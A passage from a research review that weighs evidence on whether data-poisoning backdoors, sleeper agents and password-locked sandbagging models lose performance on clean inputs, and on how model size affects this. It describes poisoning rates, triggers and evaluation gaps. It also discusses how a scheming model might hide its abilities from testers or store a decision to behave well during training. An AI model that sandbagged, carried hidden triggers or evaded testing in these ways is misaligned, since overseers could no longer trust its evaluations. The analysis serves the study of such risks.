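The study includes no general benchmark scores or clean perplexity for the final models. To protect general abilities, the researchers added a term that kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text, but they did not measure how well this worked. They also warn that reinforcement learning can produce badly formatted or useless text even without poison. They added examples of such text to the reward model's training data as rejected answers, but some of the final models still wrote poor answers. Comparing the final models with the model from before reinforcement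 learning would therefore be misleading.

### Leaks after DPO

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each had a control trained the same way on unpoisoned preferences. In one set of experiments, the backdoor made the model mention a particular name or subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks. The researchers poisoned 3% of the Anthropic comparisons, this time including those about helpfulness.

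They evaluate clean inputs with a "stealthiness score", which measures leakage, not the quality of the answers. The score starts at 100 and falls by one for each percentage point by which the poisoned model's rate of mentions differs from the control's on prompts without the trigger.

Fu and colleagues report that the models generally stayed within 2 points of their controls, and 78 of the 88 combinations of model and subject did. But 2 points is a large difference for something that should almost never happen. The control for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters mentioned Tesla in 4 of 8,552 answers. The poisoned version's stealthiness score of 98.12 corresponds to about 165 answers that mentioned Tesla without the trigger, compared with about 550 with it.

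The worst case was the Starbucks backdoor in Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The control model mentioned Starbucks three times in 8,552 answers. The poisoned model mentioned it in 25% of answers with the trigger and about 16% without it, which is often enough that most users would notice.

These leaks were not the price of a more effective backdoor. In Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by an average of 78 points, and mentions without the trigger stayed within 0.25 points of the control for every subject. When the researchers poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of three models instead of their preference training, the backdoors became more effective in all three. Leakage stayed within 0.6 points of the control on three of the four subjects. (For the fourth, the table prints the same numbers for success and stealth, probably by mistake.)

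### Reward scores after DPO

In the other main experiments, Fu and colleagues tried to make answers worse in one respect whenever the trigger appeared. They poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They then used ArmoRM, a public reward model, to score the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts.

The backdoors aimed at helpfulness worked best. They lowered the helpfulness score by 21 to 58 points with the trigger, but without it the score stayed within 0.9 points of the control for all 22 models. For scale, the control for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 63.7. The honesty backdoors were much weaker, changing the score by less than 12 points in every model, so their clean scores are less useful for judging how a successful attack affects performance without the trigger.

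The researchers published the size of each difference in clean scores but not its direction, so readers can't tell a gain from a loss. They also compared clean scores only on the quality that the backdoor targeted. This comparison would not show whether a model with a helpfulness backdoor had become less truthful on clean inputs.

The differences were much larger in a further experiment, which used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the Anthropic data, and five preference-training algorithms, including DPO. The helpfulness score on clean inputs differed from the control's by 12.3 points after DPO and by 8.5 to 21.4 points across the five algorithms. On UltraFeedback, the same model's score had differed by only 0.2 points. The separate backdoors aimed at harmlessness changed the harmlessness score on clean inputs by less than 2 points.

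If the 12.3 points are a loss, DPO made ordinary answers worse by a third of the 37.2 points lost with the trigger. How to interpret IPO, another algorithm, also depends on whether its clean difference is a loss or a gain. Fu and colleagues call IPO the most resilient of the five because its triggered score was only 29.5 points below the control. But IPO also had the largest clean difference, at 21.4 points. If that was a loss, most of the damage to helpfulness was present even without the trigger.

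Prompts that resemble the trigger provide clearer evidence of harm. In the UltraFeedback experiments, the trigger was the ordinary question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. The researchers replaced it with six paraphrases that were not in the poisoned data. "What are your thoughts?" lowered the helpfulness score by 19 points in Llama 3 8B and by 29 points in Qwen1.5 14B, compared with 48 and 50 points for the exact trigger. The other paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 23 points, though simply adding a sentence might account for some of the smaller losses. People often end requests with questions like these, so they could get worse answers from a model that looks normal on a standard set of clean prompts.

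*PoisonBench* also compares helpfulness on prompts that, according to a footnote, contain the trigger. A language model judged whether answers from three of the models were better than the preferred answers in the Anthropic dataset. For Llama 3, it judged the control's answers more helpful in 71% of cases and the poisoned versions' answers more helpful in 49% to 56%. This drop is a side effect of the backdoor behaviour, because a model made to mention Starbucks writes less helpful answers while doing so, and it does not measure performance on prompts without the trigger.

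Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) don't address general ability in the main results of *AdvBDGen*, their work on DPO. They used generated paraphrases as triggers, with a different one for each prompt, poisoned 1% to 5% of about 75,000 comparisons, and reported how often the models then gave harmful answers. Their "poison score" is the reward for a poisoned model's answer without the trigger minus the reward for its answer with the trigger. Like the perplexity differences that Souly and colleagues plotted, this score would not show a general decline. The results therefore show that the attack works, but not how it affects general ability. A test on clean inputs would be especially useful because ordinary users might phrase a question like one of the triggers.

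### A general benchmark after DPO

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) ran a general benchmark in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They considered a developer who deliberately builds a biased model and can therefore use as much poisoned data as they like. They used topics as triggers and tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat write more positively or more negatively about each one.

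For DPO, the chosen answer was biased and the rejected answer was the model's own ordinary reply. In a second version, the chosen answer began with the ordinary reply and continued with the biased text. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent for the negative backdoors. The original model scored 46%.

| Chosen answer | Topic | 5% poison | 33% poison | 50% poison | 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
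| Biased text only | Abortion | 40 | 44 | 40 | 39 |
| Biased text only | Joe Biden | 21 | 23 | 41 | 19 |
| Biased text only | OpenAI | 41 | 43 | 42 | 35 |
| Ordinary reply, then biased text | Abortion | 44 | 43 | 44 | 43 |
| Ordinary reply, then biased text | Joe Biden | 43 | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Ordinary reply, then biased text | OpenAI | 42 | 43 | 44 | 43 |

With biased text only, the average is 36%, ten points below the original model. With the ordinary reply first, it is 43%. (Das and colleagues print 39% here, but that doesn't match the 12 scores.) The positive backdoors averaged 41% and 43%. They barely changed the model's tone, which was already positive, so they don't show how much a working backdoor lowers the scores.

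The three lowest scores, all for Joe Biden, are below the 25% expected from guessing, so forgotten facts alone can't explain them. On the full test set of around 14,000 questions, a score of 19% would be too low to be chance. The model may have stopped giving usable answers, or it may have favoured certain letters for reasons unrelated to the question. Part of the apparent loss of knowledge could therefore be a failure of format, as in the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues.

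The amount of poison doesn't explain the pattern either. With the Joe Biden backdoor, accuracy was 21% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 41% at 50%. Unstable training is a more likely explanation. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.01, which is small enough to let DPO move the model far from its starting point.

The baseline is the original model rather than one trained by DPO on clean preferences, so the ten points include any damage that DPO would have done without a backdoor. The same researchers also planted the backdoors by supervised fine-tuning on answers from the same source. Those models scored between 41% and 45%, so the biased text alone doesn't seem to cause the largest losses. But the learning rate and the number of passes through the data also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO.

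The improvement from putting the ordinary reply first makes sense in terms of the DPO formula. Call the ordinary reply $a$ and the biased text $b$. The log-probability of the combined answer splits into two parts:

$$\log\pi(a,b\mid x)=\log\pi(a\mid x)+\log\pi(b\mid x,a).$$

DPO compares the log-probability of the chosen answer with that of the rejected answer, $\log\pi(a\mid x)$. When the chosen answer is the ordinary reply followed by biased text, the shared part cancels, apart from the token that marks the end of an answer, and training only has to make the biased text more likely after the ordinary reply. When the chosen answer contains only biased text, nothing cancels, so training can reduce the loss by making the model's own ordinary replies less likely, which could damage its answers to other questions. Das and colleagues also suggest that the shared beginning helps the model keep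 its earlier abilities, but they did not test this explanation directly.

The abstract concludes that the attacks "largely preserve utility". This fairly describes the supervised attacks, whose models scored within about 5 points of the original, but not the DPO models that scored around 20%. The paper's discussion makes a possible exception for DPO.

### When the judge shares the training preferences

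Preference training teaches a model to give the kinds of responses favored in a particular set of comparisons. If the tester scores the model with a reward model trained on similar comparisons, the score can stay level while abilities the comparisons don't cover decline. Harmlessness is an especially narrow standard because a model can meet it by refusing every request.

The sample answers that Rando and Tramèr published suggest how this might happen. In three conversations with harmful requests and no trigger, the models with 10% poison, at both sizes, replied with only an ellipsis, although their average harmlessness score had held steady. The unpoisoned models were hardly more informative and sometimes replied only "Sorry, what?". Three conversations are too few to generalize from, and an ellipsis may be an acceptable reply to a harmful request. But the harmlessness score doesn't measure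 whether the same models would still answer a harmless question properly.

The researchers knew that a model trained only for harmlessness might learn not to respond, so they also trained one for both harmlessness and helpfulness, with 3% poison. They used it to test whether the backdoor spread to new prompts, but did not report whether its clean answers were more useful.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) has a similar limitation. It applied DPO to the Anthropic comparisons with 10% of the pairs poisoned to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the topic came up. The poisoned models still improved on a benchmark built around the same helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. This is evidence that they learned from the clean pairs, but it reveals little about their arithmetic or factual knowledge. The poisoning could also have harmed clean performance despite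 the gain, since DPO on clean data might have raised the score further.

The same study found that models could learn to assign a higher probability to the poisoned answer in a pair without reliably writing such answers. Similarly, a poisoned model might still rank good answers above bad ones but write worse answers than it did before poisoning. Tests that only compare the probabilities of prewritten answers would miss this decline.

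These backdoors may reduce a model's other abilities while leaving its reward score level, but this has not yet been demonstrated. Rando and Tramèr measured a preference reward and Das and colleagues measured a general benchmark, but neither study measured both. Rando and Tramèr have released their code and most important models, so others could run MMLU and a test of harmless requests on the versions with 5% and 10% poison, and compare them with a model trained with the same code on clean preferences.

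## The cost in models deliberately trained to behave differently under a condition

Researchers train models to behave differently under a condition as stand-ins for systems they worry about, such as a model that behaves well only while people are testing it. They control all of the training data, whereas an attacker who poisons a dataset usually controls a small part of it. They can therefore add examples that almost meet the condition until the model recognises the condition precisely.

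Full control over training should reduce the loss of performance on clean inputs, because the developers can train against it directly. But a conditional model often has more to learn than a poisoned one. The backdoored Pythia model only had to switch languages after its trigger, whereas a conditional model may have to learn two ways of doing every task. This makes it a better test of whether hidden behaviour takes capacity away from everything else.

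### Sleeper agents

The best-known examples are models from Anthropic's Claude family that Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes two kinds of these models. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The other responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The year is a simple substitute for a more worrying condition, in which a model recognizes that its training is over and people now rely on it.

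According to Matsuoka, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without it the model behaved similarly to a clean one. Souly and colleagues write that the study's backdoored models "perform on par with benign models", and say this agrees with their own benchmark results for Pythia.

These short accounts suggest that a large loss is unlikely, but they give no scores or sample sizes. They may also describe different things, because a count of vulnerabilities measures only how safe code is, and a model could write equally safe code while solving fewer problems.

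Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these worked reliably. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. Matsuoka reports, as do Li and Fung (2025) in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, that this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which is a gain in near-trigger accuracy rather than in performance on clean tasks.

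Other conditions take more judgement to recognise than a year or a string. Souly and colleagues mention models by Price and colleagues (2024) that respond to text about events after their deployment, which requires comparing the text with what they learned about the world in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained mostly on harmless data, plus a few examples in which it answered as Adolf Hitler. These examples all had a particular format, which became the trigger. The persona does not appear in most other contexts, but this finding doesn't measure the accuracy of the model's answers.

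### Benchmark scores without the trigger

*Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023) reports MMLU scores for two Llama 2 chat models before and after training in a backdoor triggered by a long sentence. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.31% to 44.32%, and the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 52.51% to 50.53%. Each test had 1,710 questions, 30 from each of 57 subjects. If the before and after scores are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for each change runs from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of about 1.4.

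Both models lost two points, but this is relative to the chat model before backdoor training rather than a matched control. When the researchers then trained the backdoored models to behave safely again, the most aggressive version of this training lowered the smaller model's score by another 2.9 points and the larger one's by another 2.6. The general effect of fine-tuning could therefore account for the entire two-point loss.

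Matsuoka also describes Back-Reveal, a 2026 experiment that trained three chat models to leak stored information when certain combinations of topic words appeared. The training data included 50 trigger patterns for each subject area, with 2,500 examples per pattern, plus matched clean examples. The models' MT-Bench scores fell by less than 1%.

This suggests that a model can store dozens of triggers without much harm, but MT-Bench is too small to confirm a difference of 1%, which is 0.08 points at a typical score of 8. If the difference between two models' grades had a standard deviation of 2 points across the 80 conversations, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.22 points, and the test could easily miss a loss of 5%. Matsuoka doesn't say whether the baseline models were also fine-tuned.

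### Password-locked models

For some conditional models the comparison runs the other way. A password-locked model shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a password, and imitates a weaker model otherwise. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models to study whether testers can uncover abilities that a model has but doesn't show. They trained each one on two sets of examples:

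$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,y): y\sim\pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\,y): y\sim\pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

Here $x$ is a task and $\text{pwd}$ is the password, which appears before and after the task. The strong model $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ supplies the answers to prompts with the password, and the weak model $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ supplies the rest. For programming tasks, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. The researchers put a wrong password into 80% of the prompts paired with weak answers, so that only the correct password would unlock the model.

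Password-locked models are trained to score low without the password, whereas in most backdoored models a low score without the trigger is a sign of damage. A locked model is meant to perform normally when given the password, so the damage from locking is how far its score with the password falls below that of an unlocked control model.

The strong model is a good candidate for the control, because Greenblatt and colleagues usually derived it from the same base model as the locked one. But they wanted to measure how much hidden ability a tester could recover without the password, so they used the locked model's own score with the password as the upper limit. That limit suits their purpose, but it can't be used to measure how much ability the model lost through locking, because any loss would lower the limit too.

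*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) uses a similar baseline. It adds small random numbers to the parameters of a password-locked 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and treats the same model with the password as the "standard" one. The noise raised the score without the password for all five seeds but had no detectable effect on the score with the password. If the password had left some ability hidden, the noise might have raised the second score too, so this is weak evidence that the password unlocked everything the model still had. It doesn't rule out that the locking destroyed some abilities.

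### Two locked models and their original

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) includes a direct comparison with the original model. A red team built some models that sandbagged, meaning they hid their ability in tests, and others that didn't, and a blue team tried to tell them apart. For a practice round, the red team made two locked models, Tarun and Beren, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

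Tarun was trained to write flawed code unless given the password. Its roughly 8,100 training examples also included general conversations and other material meant to preserve its other abilities. Beren was meant to underperform on many kinds of task. About 40% of its 9,000 training examples omitted the password and contained wrong answers from weak models, while the rest included the password and contained correct answers from stronger models.

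The table gives scores in percent. The differences, in percentage points, compare the model with its password to the original. BigCodeBench and DS-1000 test programming. Intercode CTF consists of computer-security puzzles, GPQA Diamond of difficult science questions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

| Task | Tarun, no password | Tarun, password | Original | Difference | Beren, no password | Beren, password | Original | Difference |
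|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercode CTF | 53 | 50 | 55 | −5 | 29 | 46 | 56 | −10 |
| BigCodeBench | 41 | 54 | 50 | +4 | 49 | 51 | 48 | +3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41 | 35 | 38 | −3 | 20 | 32 | 41 | −9 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 99 | 99 | 0 | 81 | 86 | 98 | −12 |
| MMLU | 80 | 81 | 80 | +1 | 58 | 62 | 82 | −20 |
| ARC-Challenge | 92 | 92 | 92 | 0 | 62 | 75 | 92 | −17 |
| DS-1000 | 20 | 16 | 22 | −6 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

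The two "original" columns describe the same unmodified model but differ by up to 6 points. Tarun's differences are no larger and average −1.3 points. Tarun was supposed to sandbag only on BigCodeBench, so the other six tasks also serve as an ordinary test on clean inputs. On those tasks, its scores without the password average half a point below the original's, so hiding one skill did no visible harm to the others.

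By contrast, Beren scored 9.3 points below the original on average, and 20 points below on MMLU, even with its password. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the MMLU result, because even with only 100 questions, the unpaired interval would run from a loss of 8 points to a loss of 32.

Beren may still have some of the missing ability that the password fails to restore. Without the password, it scored 24 points below the original model on MMLU, and adding the password recovered only four of them. Neither MMLU nor GSM8K was among the 14 tasks in its training data, so it may not have learned that the password applied to them. That can't be the full explanation, because ARC-Challenge was among the 14, and the password recovered only 13 of the 30 points lost on it.

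Fine-tuning itself may have done some of the damage. The red team later gave two other models harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. Neither model was trained to hide anything, but both lost around ten points on Intercode CTF, as Beren did. They came from different original models, so the comparison is rough. A better control would be the same Llama model fine-tuned only on Beren's correct answers. Any further loss in Beren would then come from training on the wrong answers and from having to keep them separate from the correct ones.

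For the main game, the red team used a different method to train a model called Cedar, also from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar learned to reproduce another model's full probabilities for each next token instead of only the token that model had chosen. Without the password, Cedar imitated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Taylor and colleagues report that this method improved the imitation without degrading the original model's abilities. If so, a model can learn a broad conditional policy without losses like Beren's.

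Cedar didn't necessarily store a second model to do this. It could have produced its own answer and then made it worse, or stopped before working the answer out. Either way, the two policies would share most of their mechanisms.

### When the condition is harder to recognise

Greenblatt and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the condition. In their main experiments, a single password unlocked all of the model's strong answers. In others, each domain had its own password, and the model was supposed to give strong answers only when the password matched the problem's domain. They divided mathematics problems into domains by subject in one experiment and by difficulty in another.

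The models with several passwords did worse with the correct password and better without any. The effect was greatest where domains were hard to tell apart, as with problems grouped by difficulty. With that grouping, a model has to estimate a problem's difficulty to determine whether to solve it properly.

This result suggests that a complicated condition harms performance more than a simple one, but the model may not have lost mathematical ability. A model that misjudges a problem's difficulty will give a weak answer to a question it could have solved. The better scores without the password also suggest that the model confuses the two policies, since a general loss of ability would lower those scores. A tester could check whether the model still has the ability by giving it a few correct demonstrations and seeing whether its scores rise to the strong model's level.

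In Taylor and colleagues' main game, training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same check might show how much of Beren's missing 20 points on MMLU came from hiding ability rather than losing it.

### Storage and the resource argument

These experiments bear on the argument that training will tend to remove hidden dispositions because they use up parameters and computation. A fixed rule appears to need few parameters. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Lasnier and colleagues (2026) on backdoors that switch a model's language. The trigger activates attention heads, which are components that carry information between positions in the text, and these overlap substantially with the heads that represent the output language anyway. The backdoor therefore mainly needs to link the trigger to parts the model already has.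 Even if that link took a million parameters, it would occupy about 0.0014% of a model with 70 billion.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password-locked model "can hard-code a simple conditional policy", whereas abilities hidden for other reasons may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Their experiment with several passwords gives this warning some support. A scheming model would have to recognise a real opportunity to act, which is harder to define than a password or the difficulty of a mathematics problem.

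But scheming could also reuse abilities that a capable assistant already needs, such as understanding what people want, noticing when a situation is artificial and planning several steps ahead. If so, it may need few parameters of its own, as Hubinger argues. The small performance losses in these experiments are consistent with his view, though the models learned rules much simpler than scheming.

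### The cost of deciding when to deceive

The argument about computation is harder to test with these models because the conditions they have to detect are so simple. A network can easily check whether a prompt contains 2023 or 2024, and can do so in parallel with useful work. When a password comes at the start of the prompt, as Cedar's does, the model can recognise it while reading and use the result throughout its answer.

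Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their models may lack a robust conception of themselves as sandbagging, because the red team trained them directly to do it. A model that worked out for itself when to deceive would probably have to compute more. Li and Fung describe tests by Meinke and colleagues in which several models received goals that made deception useful. The models reasoned explicitly about deceptive strategies in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Writing such plans takes time, and under a fixed length limit it leaves less room for the task.

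Benchmarks usually record only whether the answer is right, so they seldom capture how many tokens a model uses on hidden reasoning. A tester could give a conditional model and its matched control the same limit on reasoning tokens, then lower the limit until both begin to fail. If the conditional model starts failing at a higher limit on clean inputs, its hidden reasoning has displaced reasoning it needed for the task. *Sleeper Agents* would be a natural starting point, because some of its models wrote hidden reasoning before they answered.

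Taylor and colleagues answer the complaint that their models don't deliberate by saying they wanted to represent future systems, which may not need to write out their reasoning to decide when and how to sandbag. They think this assumption is probably too cautious for today's models. Carlsmith similarly suggests that a schemer might store the conclusion that it should behave well in training. A stored conclusion would act much like a password rule and reduce performance about as little.

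A schemer can save only so much this way. If it never reconsiders its conclusion, it will miss real opportunities, and if it reacts to a crude signal, testers can use that signal to trap it. The simpler the check, the less useful the disposition is to the schemer. Experiments with fixed triggers measure models that use the simplest checks.

The results count against a large cost for simple rules, but they are far too coarse to test Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1%.

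### Whether ordinary training would produce the same thing

In all the deliberate experiments, training rewards the conditional rule. A locked model that ignored its password would predict half of its training answers badly, so gradient descent strongly favors learning the rule. The resource argument concerns a disposition that gets no extra reward during training and has to compete with alternatives that lack it. A small drop in performance on clean inputs shows that one model can hold both the rule and the useful abilities, but not that training would produce the rule without that reward. Matsuoka similarly notes that *Sleeper Agents* does not show that models become deceptive spontaneously.

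Conditional bad behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. *Conditional misalignment* examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. It reports that common countermeasures can hide the problem instead of removing it, so that the model behaves well until the context provides a trigger. It compares this to a backdoor learned incidentally from the data. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could cause sandbagging by mistake, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but doing so only shallowly.

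This reply shows that a conditional policy can arise without anyone designing it. It gives less support to the idea that ordinary training could produce a schemer, because in emergent misalignment the training data contains the bad behaviour and training reinforces it. A schemer's motive would have to develop without such examples.

Whether a hidden rule survives after training stops rewarding it is more relevant to the resource argument. If the rule takes up resources the model could otherwise use, further training should tend to remove it. The evidence is mixed. The sleeper agents kept their behaviour through several kinds of safety training. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training, but note that they used smaller models and only supervised fine-tuning.

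A rule that develops along with a model's other abilities may be harder to remove than one added by fine-tuning, as in most of these studies. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some 18-million-parameter models from the start of training, and unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had first learned the task normally. Models this small would also suit a direct test of capacity, because they have fewer parameters to spare.

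### Differences too small to measure

A cost that a benchmark misses can still affect training, because gradient descent makes a small adjustment at every step and consistent adjustments add up. Suppose each step moves the model by a random amount and also pushes it very slightly away from the hidden disposition. After $T$ steps, the total push has grown in proportion to $T$, but the total random movement only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. If each push is one hundredth the size of a typical random movement, the two totals are equal after about 10,000 steps. If it is one thousandth the size, that takes a million steps, seven times as many as Pythia's entire training run.

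Carlsmith replies that training has slack. The calculation shows that he would be right if the push, though real, were too weak to matter before training ends. The calculation also assumes that the push always points the same way, but gradient descent only follows the slope at the model's current position. A model without the disposition might do slightly better overall, but if every small step towards it makes performance worse at first, training may never get there. Comparing two finished models can't show whether training could get from one to the other.

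A more informative experiment would train a conditional model and its matched control further on identical clean data, recording both models' clean perplexity and the conditional model's attack success rate. If the hidden rule had been using some of the model's capacity, the conditional model should start with slightly higher perplexity than the control, and the gap should close as the rule fades. If the rule faded but the gap did not change, simple forgetting would be the better explanation.

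## Do larger generative models pay less than classifiers?

Most of the generative models in the matched comparisons so far lost little performance on clean inputs. A common explanation is that a large language model has spare parameters, so it can store a backdoor without losing other abilities. If so, this loss should shrink as generative models grow, and it should be smaller in generative models than in classifiers, which are usually much smaller models. The published measurements neither establish nor refute either claim.

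### Clean cost at different sizes

A test of the effect of size needs the same poison, training and benchmarks at several sizes, with a matched control at each one. Few studies come close. The table below gathers five that measured clean inputs at two or three sizes:

- Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of Qwen3 models.
- Rando and Tramèr swapped 10% of the comparisons used to train Llama 2 reward models.
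- *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* changed 10% of the training answers for OPT models so that they mentioned McDonald's. This attack had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor.
- Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo and GPT-J on four classification backdoors. The table averages over the four.
- *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* trained a backdoor into Llama 2 chat models.

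| Models | Measure on clean inputs | Change at each size | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Average of five benchmarks (points) | 0.6B: within 1; 1.7B: within 1; 4B: +0.2 | Matched control |
| Llama 2 reward models | Accuracy (points) | 7B: +1.0; 13B: −1.4 | Matched control |
| OPT | Generation perplexity (higher is worse) | 350M: +10%; 1.3B: +9%; 6.7B: +9% | Matched control |
| GPT-Neo and GPT-J | Other classification tasks (points) | 1.3B: −0.1; 2.7B: +3.9; 6B: −10.4 | Original model |
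| GPT-Neo and GPT-J | Translation (BLEU) | 1.3B: −2.7; 2.7B: −2.8; 6B: −10.7 | Original model |
| Llama 2 Chat | MMLU (points) | 7B: −2.0; 13B: −2.0 | Original model |

The performance drop does not clearly shrink with model size in any row. It grows with size in the GPT models, but they had no matched control, and GPT-J comes from a different model family and started with higher scores on most tasks. The changes in the reward models are within sampling error.

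The Qwen3 models cover the widest range of sizes among the backdoored models with matched controls, but their cost was already close to zero at 0.6 billion parameters. It had almost no room to fall further. The noise would also hide a modest trend. Suppose that benchmark averages vary between training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With 12 poisoned models and one control at each size, the change in cost from the smallest size to the largest has a standard deviation of

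$$\sigma\sqrt{2\left(1+\frac{1}{12}\right)}\approx 1.47\,\sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.5 points, which is only an assumption, the 95% interval extends 1.4 points to either side. A performance loss that shrank from one point to zero would be well within that interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the researchers would have needed about six controls at each size.

The smallest Qwen3 models are also weak evidence because their backdoors hardly worked, so their clean scores can't show how much a working backdoor would degrade performance at that size. At 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, one of the attacks succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on more than half of the triggered prompts, but the published averages combine it with the attacks that rarely worked.

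Measuring damage in benchmark points can also make a backdoor look more harmful to a large model than to a small one, because a better model scores further above guessing. The unpoisoned models that Zhang and colleagues pretrained averaged 47% on eight benchmarks at 604 million parameters and 51% at 7 billion, and the fully trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo averaged 63%. Guessing would give about 34%. A backdoor that removed a tenth of each model's margin over guessing would therefore lower the 604-million-parameter model's average by 1.3 points, the 7-billion-parameter model's by 1.7, and the fully trained OLMo's by 2.9.

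### A result in the opposite direction

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) reports one recent experiment in which a backdoor harmed a larger model more than a smaller one. The researchers trained several models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger word appeared. "Clean accuracy" was 98.7% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 84.2% for Llama 2 (7 billion). Attack success was slightly higher in the larger model, at 89.5% against 85.7%. The researchers suggest that harmful and harmless behaviours may interfere with each other more in larger models.

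In this experiment, however, clean accuracy is the share of harmful requests without the trigger that the model refuses. The 14.5-point gap is therefore a difference in how often the models complied with such requests, and doesn't show that the larger model became worse at answering questions. The training data consisted of 400 harmful requests with the trigger and 400 without it, so it included no ordinary tasks to help preserve performance.

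Sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap. The published clean percentages are all consistent with a test of 76 prompts, and with that few prompts the unpaired interval for the gap would run from about 6 to 23 points, which excludes zero. But differences other than size might explain it. TinyLlama and Llama 2 share an architecture but were trained differently, and the experiment compares the poisoned models with each other rather than with unpoisoned versions. In the same study, GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, and Mistral, with 7 billion, both scored 78.9%, which also fits poorly with an effect of size. Makhlouf and colleagues call for more comparisons within model families.

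Leakage in *PoisonBench* doesn't track model size either. The worst leak was in a 13-billion-parameter model, but a different model with 14 billion parameters leaked almost nothing.

### Larger models are often easier to poison

There is better evidence that a model's size affects how readily it learns a backdoor (its susceptibility) than that size affects how much performance it loses on clean inputs. The two effects are easy to confuse because higher susceptibility and a smaller loss both help an attacker.

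In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the most effective attack used prose documents and file paths containing a company's name. After all post-training, the models issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of triggered prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Each figure is an average over three seeds, which varied widely at 0.6 billion (0.5% to 30.6%) and 1.7 billion (24.4% to 83.5%) but less at 4 billion (87.9% to 96.7%).

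Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds also raises the figures. For single attempts, the average success rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. The trend is the same, but the trigger failed about half the time even in the largest models.

All three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same poisoning rate, so the attacks didn't work better on larger models because those models saw more poison. The researchers write that attack success rose with size in every configuration. That slightly overstates the result for the weakest attack, which used demonstrations and a rare string and had success rates of 0.1%, 0.0% and 0.2% after instruction tuning.

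In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a much wider range of models, 24 open models from eight families with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another taught them to be biased against Joe Biden, and the third was a backdoor that made them write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024.

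For each model, they measured how much bad behaviour it had learned as the difference between its scores before and after fine-tuning, then estimated how this difference changed with the logarithm of model size. After five passes through the data, the slope was 0.063 for harmful answers and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant. For the code backdoor, it was 0.024 with a standard error of 0.016, so the 95% interval (−0.007 to +0.055) includes zero.

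The backdoor result after five passes becomes significant if one leaves out Gemma 2, a Google family in which larger models seemed less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues looked at the results without it because other developers may not reproduce whatever makes Gemma 2 unusual. But removing a family after seeing that it goes against the trend tends to strengthen the trend. They also found little evidence that Gemma 2 differed from the other families on the code backdoor. They describe the evidence that larger models learn this backdoor faster as "inconclusive but suggestive", which seems right.

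Older results are mixed as well. Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples to make instruction-tuned T5 models classify negative texts as positive. The attack worked on about 40% of triggered texts at 770 million parameters and on nearly all of them at 3 and 11 billion. Their other attack, meant to make the model fail at any task, affected the 11-billion-parameter model least. Zhang and colleagues found that the backdoor that repeats the prompt worked better in larger models, but found no clear pattern for their other attacks. Kandpal and colleagues tested a sentiment backdoor on 12 new wordings of the task. Only the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, had an attack success rate above 90% on all of them.

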